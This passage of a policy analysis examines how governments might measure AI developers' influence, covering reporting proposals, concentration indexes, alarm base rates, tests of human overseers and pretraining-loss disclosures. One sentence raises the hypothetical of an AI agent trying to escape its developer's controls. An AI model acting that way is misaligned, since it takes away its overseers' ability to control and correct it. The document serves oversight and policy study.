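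These figures would be good evidence of how far AI companies have handed decisions over to their agents, which at Anthropic already work several hours for each hour that employees do. But the public would see little beyond annual totals and summaries of safety and oversight. The plan also doesn't cover customers, so it wouldn't show whether anyone outside the company depended on the developer.

Other safety legislation covers internal use mainly as a source of danger. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer might report an agent that tried to escape its controls, but it wouldn't have to disclose how many agents it runs.

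According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the part of the draft that covers audits and transparency reports.

The federal draft could also end some useful reporting. Legislation in New York and Illinois requires large developers to keep state agencies informed about who owns them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft contains no such requirement and would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

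### Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a comparable requirement on online platforms and search engines, which must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Voluntary AI reports lack a total like this. However, the figure measures how many people use a service rather than how much work it does, and it doesn't cover a developer's sales to businesses.

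The EU's AI Act treats a model's reach as one reason to impose stricter rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Because that threshold concerns only one model's total reach, it wouldn't show whether those users were spread across the economy or all worked in banking.

Financial regulation offers the most useful precedent. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. For important functions, the register also covers key subcontractors. A supervisor could discover that forty banks with different software suppliers all rely on the same AI developer, if the banks know this and record it. No equivalent register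 covers hospitals, newspapers or government ministries.

### A minimal report

A short quarterly report with five items could supply most of what the American proposals leave out. Some of the items have no close precedent in those proposals.

| Item | What it would reveal | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or computing time, by customers' industry | Each provider's share of each sector | Brookings, but with providers kept separate |
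| Share of use from the ten largest customers, with resellers marked | Dependence hidden behind other companies' products | None |
| Use by each government department, including through contractors | Public bodies that rely on one model | None |
| Computing power used for the developer's own work | Resources that customer figures leave out | ARI, for automated AI research |
| Computing power used by agents, and how often people review their work | How far people have handed over tasks | ARI, for the developer's own research |

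The company that runs a model would file the report and name the model's developer. For example, Microsoft would report the OpenAI models running on its cloud, and OpenAI would report only what it runs itself. This would prevent double counting and let analysts calculate shares by developer or by cloud company.

The largest customers' share of a developer's output can indicate power on either side. A developer that sells 40% of its output to one customer may depend on that customer more than the customer depends on it. But if the customer is a reseller, thousands of hospitals and offices may rely on the developer without appearing in its records. Resellers above a certain size should therefore also report their own customers' industries.

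Government use would need an exception for secret work, but companies could still report a single total for all military and intelligence agencies, which would reveal little about any operation. Agent activity is harder to report. A developer can measure how long an agent works between instructions, but not whether the customer's staff check the result, so large customers would have to report how often they do. Even with that information, the report would measure use and dependence rather than effects.

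### Trade secrets and privacy

AI companies have good reason to protect their users' conversations from competitors. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) describes how researchers trained a model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The model reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, and the training cost only $300. But the researchers needed the text of the conversations, and a competitor can't train a model on an aggregate figure, such as 3 billion tokens used by hospitals.

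Competitors could still learn a company's best markets from totals by industry. Delaying the reports would reduce this harm, and the Warner–Budd bill accepts only data at least 91 days old. A three-month delay would matter little for detecting a slow shift in influence. US accounting rules already require listed companies to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of revenue, so some reporting on large customers would not be new.

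Nicholas considers privacy the main risk to users, and sees little risk in reports that contain only summary statistics. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. The company couldn't classify those conversations by task, but it would presumably still count the tokens to charge for them. The minimal report could therefore include customers that studies of conversations must omit.

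Protecting companies' secrets is harder when a market has few suppliers. Statistical agencies usually withhold a figure if one or two companies account for most of it. Applied to AI, that rule would hide the sectors where one provider dominates. Publishing only the HHI could still reveal companies' shares. If everyone knows that a sector has two suppliers, an HHI of 6,800 means that their shares are 80% and 20%. An agency could instead publish a broad range, such as "above 5,000", which would warn the public without giving exact shares.

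### Small firms and open-weight models

Compulsory reports could burden start-ups but barely affect Google. The law could avoid most of this burden by exempting small providers, which make little difference to measures of concentration. Suppose it exempts every provider with less than 1% of total use, and these providers together have 10%. They can add no more than 10 points to the HHI, since 10 × 1² = 10.

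Leaving exempt small firms out of the denominator would cause a larger error. A provider with 45% of all use would appear to have 50% if the exempt firms' 10% were missing. Collecting one annual total from each small firm would prevent this error and require almost no work, because providers already count tokens for billing.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because when organisations run them themselves, no provider sees the use. Suppose two providers account for 60% and 40% of reported use, which gives an HHI of 5,200. If many small organisations running their own models account for 10% of all use, the true HHI is about 4,200. If they account for 40%, it is about 1,900. An agency would have to publish a range and use business surveys to narrow it.

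Cloud companies could report some of this use, since many organisations rent computers to run open-weight models. Nicholas warns that monitoring by hosting services raises greater privacy concerns. Cloud companies could report hours of computing time by industry without looking at what customers run, but then they couldn't distinguish AI chatbots from weather models, for example, unless customers told them.

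The missing use also matters less for some kinds of influence. DeepSeek can't switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded, or change its behaviour overnight, so it has less power over that hospital than over one that uses its online service. An error in the model could still affect both.

### Could a government misuse the data?

A detailed report would show the government who depends on which AI system. Officials could use it to find out which developer supplies a hostile newspaper or an opposition party, then threaten that developer's contracts. This danger is plausible, since a federal judge has already found that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, and ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria.

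Officials might also interfere with the published figures. Under the Hawley–Warner bill, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish reports. In 2025, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after accusing her without evidence of rigging employment data. Axios reports that economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could undermine confidence in the bureau. A president who wanted to show that AI was creating jobs, or that a favoured company wasn't dominant, could put the same pressure on the bureau over AI statistics.

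The usual protection is a law that limits what an agency may do with the data. Brookings suggests rules like those of the Census Bureau, which may use companies' answers only for statistics and may not pass them to the police or regulators. The Warner–Budd bill would forbid agencies from drawing negative conclusions about companies that decline to take part. Such rules help, but they depend on officials obeying them and on courts acting quickly when officials don't.

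Collecting less detail is safer. Customers could choose their industry from a list when they open an account, so developers could report totals by industry without giving the government any names. Some customers would choose the wrong industry, and the figures would be less accurate than if the Census Bureau matched names to its own records. For a measure of each provider's share, that loss of accuracy seems worth accepting to avoid creating a central list of who uses whose AI.

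Under ARI's plan, the government would see the detailed figures, but the public would have to rely on the government's summary. If developers published their company-wide totals when they sent them to the agency, journalists and researchers could check the official statistics against them. The total for government use is especially important to publish, because officials who had come to rely on a single developer might not want anyone to know.

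## Would these indicators give a true warning?

Even with complete reports from every AI company, governments would have dozens of figures, some rising and some falling, and no rule for deciding when together they justify a warning. An analyst could merge the figures into one index, but the result would depend heavily on how much weight each figure gets. Another option is to set a separate alarm threshold for each figure, but most of the alarms would be false if real shifts in influence are rare.

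### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a merged index. It follows Dahl in treating power as a relation between two actors, A and B, and describes each relation along several dimensions. The example in the last column is invented.

| Dimension | Meaning | An AI developer's power over a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | What A can draw on | The model inside the hospital's software |
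| Means | How A uses it | Changing the model's advice |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | The order in which doctors see patients |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each action | From 0.50 to 0.60 |

They also include what A gives up to exert influence and what B loses by complying. The index would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society, government and the technology sector. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships and, with six dimensions for each, 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the finished index might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would make 156 relationships and 936 entries.

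Bases are fairly easy to measure but degree is not, so the index would rely on proxies for many entries. For example, it would use the number of press releases an actor issues to estimate its means of influencing politics. Kim and colleagues admit that this proxy doesn't capture whether the media take up the actor's topics.

They would have a panel of experts from all four groups choose the indicators by the Delphi method. Panel members answer questions anonymously, organisers summarise the answers, and members revise their views over further rounds until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because a campaigner might otherwise hesitate to contradict an expert from a large AI company. The procedure can produce an index that all four groups accept, but the experts' agreement is weak evidence that the index measures power correctly, especially when some of them work for the companies it covers.

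The index is still a design and has no published scores. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend ten steps for building such an index, and the paper deals with the first, the theory. Choosing weights and testing how much they matter are later steps. The design also covers only one of the two kinds of AI influence, because it defines influence as a relation among human actors in which one actor's behaviour moves in the direction another wants. If AI systems took over decisions without any person gaining from it, the index might not change.

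### How weights can reverse a ranking

A hypothetical index has two parts, resources and effects, each scored from 0 to 100. Company A owns many chips but has little influence on what people do, so it scores 90 for resources and 20 for effects. Company B owns fewer chips but runs a popular assistant, so it scores 40 for resources and 60 for effects.

| Method | A | B | More powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
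| Equal weights | 55 | 50 | A |
| 30% resources, 70% effects | 41 | 54 | B |
| Equal weights, geometric mean | 42 | 49 | B |
| Equal weights, after a third company doubles its chips | 32.5 | 40 | B |

B overtakes A if resources count for less than 44% of the total. The right weight can't be measured, because it depends on how much one cares about what a company could do compared with what it does now.

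The third row uses a geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two scores, which penalises an actor for being weak on one part. In the last row, each resource score is assumed to be a percentage of the largest owner's chip stock. When that owner, a third company, doubles its stock, A's resource score drops from 90 to 45 and B's from 40 to 20. A and B then swap places, even though their own chip stocks haven't changed.

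Giving every indicator the same weight doesn't avoid the problem. If seven of an index's ten indicators measure resources, resources make up 70% of the total weight without anyone having decided that they should. This mistake would be easy to make with AI, because chips, data centres, investment and revenue are easier to count than decisions that AI has changed.

A merged index can also hide opposite movements. If news audiences spread across more outlets in the same year that hospitals come to depend on one AI developer, the two changes may cancel out. A dashboard avoids this by showing the figures side by side. For example, *Tracking AI Influence*, a website on gradual disempowerment, displays indicators of AI's influence on important functions of society with recent news. But visitors must weigh the figures themselves, without guidance on how many worrying ones amount to a warning.

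### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a real shift in influence has a 2% chance of starting in any year. An indicator catches 80% of shifts, and it misfires in 10% of quiet years. If 50 countries used it for 20 years, the 1,000 results would look like this on average:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No shift | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

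Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, or 14%. The same problem arises with software that looks for AI-written text where such text is rare. Written as a formula, the probability that an alarm is right is:

P(shift, given an alarm) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.14

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. It raises the probability of a shift from 2% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.5%. A government would have to investigate about seven alarms for each real shift it found. That would be well worth doing if each investigation took a few analysts three months. But breaking up a company because of one alarm would usually be a mistake.

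A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable, but the indicator then misses more shifts. If it gave false alarms in only 1% of quiet years and detected half of all shifts, about half of its alarms would be correct.

The assumed 2% base rate is a bigger problem than the choice of threshold. Doctors can estimate how common a disease is and try a test on patients whose diagnosis they know, but nobody has a list of confirmed shifts in AI influence, so both the base rate and the share of shifts these indicators catch are guesses. With the same indicator, an alarm would be right 4% of the time if the base rate were 0.5%, and 47% of the time if it were 10%. People who disagree about how likely a concentration of AI power is will therefore interpret the same alarm very differently, and the alarm alone will do little to settle their disagreement.

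Adding indicators creates another problem. If twenty independent indicators each misfire in 5% of quiet years, the chance that at least one of them misfires in a given quiet year is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Together, the twenty indicators would give a false alarm in almost two years out of three. An agency could wait until three of them go off in the same year, which would cut false alarms to about 7.5% of quiet years. But this rule works badly for a narrow shift. If AI took over decisions only in the courts, perhaps two of the twenty indicators would register it. Even if each of these caught 80% of such shifts, the alarm would sound only 46% of the time, and only when at least one unrelated indicator also misfired.

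The indicators aren't independent either. Suppose two indicators both have the 80% and 10% rates of the first example, and both give an alarm. The probability of a real shift rises to 57% if their errors are unrelated, but stays at 14% if they always err together, because the second alarm then adds no information. Several studies of AI text use the same company's detector, and several estimates of AI prices and market shares come from OpenRouter, so agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it seems.

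Waiting for an alarm to persist reduces false alarms from random noise, but many errors in these series also persist. For example, the Census Bureau's new question about "Super Intelligence" could raise or lower the measured adoption rate in every later survey round.

### Is more use a loss of power?

A warning based on accurate statistics can still be wrong if the statistics are misinterpreted. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures count uses of AI that strengthen people together with uses that weaken them. For example, the adoption rate rises when a small charity has AI draft its legal letters, which may let it stand up to its landlord for the first time. It also rises when a council lets AI draft its decisions on housing, even though the council may be losing control of those decisions.

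The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with closer evidence, starting with interviews of people who use AI in a given industry or for a given task. It also suggests treating people as less powerful if they say they are, or if they can no longer predict important features of how a system behaves. An artist who can produce the picture they had in mind has more power than one who types a request and picks from whatever the AI offers.

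Predictability seems a better sign of empowerment than the number of options. The post argues that a person given a remote control for the universe by an AI would not be particularly empowered if the AI didn't explain the buttons. A manager whose AI system can run any part of the company may be in a similar position if they can't predict what it will do.

Self-reports are probably the weakest of these remedies. People can report a loss of control only if they notice it, and someone who chooses among three options may never learn that the AI left out a fourth. Interviews have the same limit, though a good interviewer could ask how the options came about. Neither would reveal much about an institution whose staff are happy to let the AI decide.

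The post's test of human overseers, in which an examiner slips in cases the overseers should reject, doesn't depend on what people notice or admit. But it needs sound cases as well as flawed ones. If officials in one office reject 60% of flawed recommendations and 5% of sound ones, the gap of 55 percentage points reflects their judgement. If officials in another office reject 60% of both, they catch the same share of flawed recommendations without distinguishing them from sound ones.

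One commenter on the post likes the test but thinks it would mostly catch failures that are easy to define in advance. Officials may recognise a bad recommendation and still let it through because overruling the AI would make them liable if something went wrong. Or they may report the problem to a department that takes a year to act. To catch these failures, the examiner would have to follow each planted case to its end and see whether anything changed, which is harder to do secretly and without harming anyone.

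These tests cost too much to run everywhere, but an agency could run them where a cheap indicator has given an alarm. In the earlier table, 16 real shifts and 98 quiet years set off the indicator. If a follow-up test catches 80% of those real shifts and gives a false alarm in 5% of those quiet years, about 13 real shifts and 5 false alarms remain, so 72% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the two stages together miss 36% of real shifts. The calculation also assumes that the two stages fail for unrelated reasons, which is probably untrue if someone is hiding the shift.

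### Blind spots the indicators share

Most of the indicators record what people and companies have already done, so they can miss power that nobody has used yet. Before China put gallium exports under licence in 2023, its gallium sales abroad would have looked like ordinary trade. China's share of production did show the danger, so resources are still worth measuring even though they are a poor guide to effects. For AI, part of the unused power lies in software. A developer may be able to change the advice that thousands of companies receive, and usage figures would look normal until it did.

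Concealment is a worse problem because it affects the cases that matter most. Suppose the indicator in the first example catches 80% of ordinary shifts but only 20% of those that someone deliberately hides. If the chance of a hidden shift is also 2%, an alarm would be right 4% of the time. A year without an alarm would lower that chance only to 1.8%, which is almost no reassurance. People can hide their influence by, for example, using nonprofits that don't name their donors or networks of websites that appear to have separate owners. They can also read the published method and stay just below its thresholds.

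National averages hide change in a few decisive places. If five of a country's 1,000 public bodies let AI make their decisions, the national rate rises by only half a percentage point, even if those five are the central bank, the electoral commission, the highest court, the tax office and the army. Productivity statistics show a similar pattern. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. If a sector produces 5% of national output and its productivity grows six percentage points faster than before, the national rate, weighted by output, rises by only 0.3 points, even if that sector supplies software to everyone else.

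Official figures also come late. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve finished most of their analysis of AI and the US economy in June 2026, and their paper came out in November. They found that AI had so far had a small effect on national productivity growth, and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI. Five months is quick for research of this kind, but if AI use doubles every six months, it grows by almost 80% in five. An annual inventory can be much further out of date.

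### An acceleration inside the AI companies

In November 2026 a voluntary disclosure revealed a change in AI development that economic statistics had not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called pretraining loss. For each token in a text that the model has not seen before, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct token. Then:

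loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year. The factor depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till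 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Economic statistics could hardly have revealed this, because a better model adds to GDP or productivity only once somebody uses it, and the chart includes an internal OpenAI model. The disclosure is not direct evidence of influence, since a better model is only a base of power. But a company can use such a model for its own research before any customer or competitor has it.

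The cause of the acceleration is less clear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the results of two years' research appeared in one model around March 2026, exactly where the line bends. If gw is right, people are mistaking one company's recovery for a general explosion in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement itself. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little unseen text for the test.

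Evidence from a second company helps separate these explanations. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises an earlier report for which METR examined Anthropic's internal data. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. So a recovery at OpenAI may well explain why its curve bends so sharply, but it can't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

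Techkoll reports that two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index, show no break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, so neither gave a warning. METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem at length. Improvement in this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.

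The loss curve has also failed to give a warning when it should have. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o, which had nearly the same loss but scored only 127 on a measure of capability, against 149 for o3. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Someone watching only the loss would have missed one of the largest advances of those years. The change in 2026, however, did not show up in the capability indexes.

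Outsiders could see any of this only because the companies let them. Pachocki writes that publishing the data gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Another company, or OpenAI in another year, could decide differently. Anthropic blacked out passages in METR's report on it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An outside analyst can't take another company's silence as a sign that it has no such system.

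### When companies know the threshold

OpenAI wants to use loss to set limits as well as to provide information. As Kaplan describes the proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But a company that has to keep a figure below a limit has a reason to improve whatever the figure doesn't measure. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

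Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an estimate of how much the figure would then miss. It compares open-weight models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. If the best models gain 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5, while the official figure stayed the same. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. The figure could miss more there, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else.

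The indicators of influence are easier to manipulate than loss is. If regulators judged an AI developer by its market share, it could sell through resellers who report the use under their own names. A newspaper chain could run its AI-written articles through software that disguises them, which would lower the measured share of AI text even if its journalists wrote no more than before. US agencies have already taken some systems off the list of high-impact uses by explaining that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

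The rate at which officials overrule AI is perhaps the easiest indicator to fake. An agency that has to show independent judgement could tell its staff to reject one in fifty AI recommendations regardless of merit, producing a steady published rate of 2%. An examiner could detect this by planting flawed recommendations among sound ones and checking whether staff reject both equally often, but the test only works if the agency doesn't know which ones the examiner planted.
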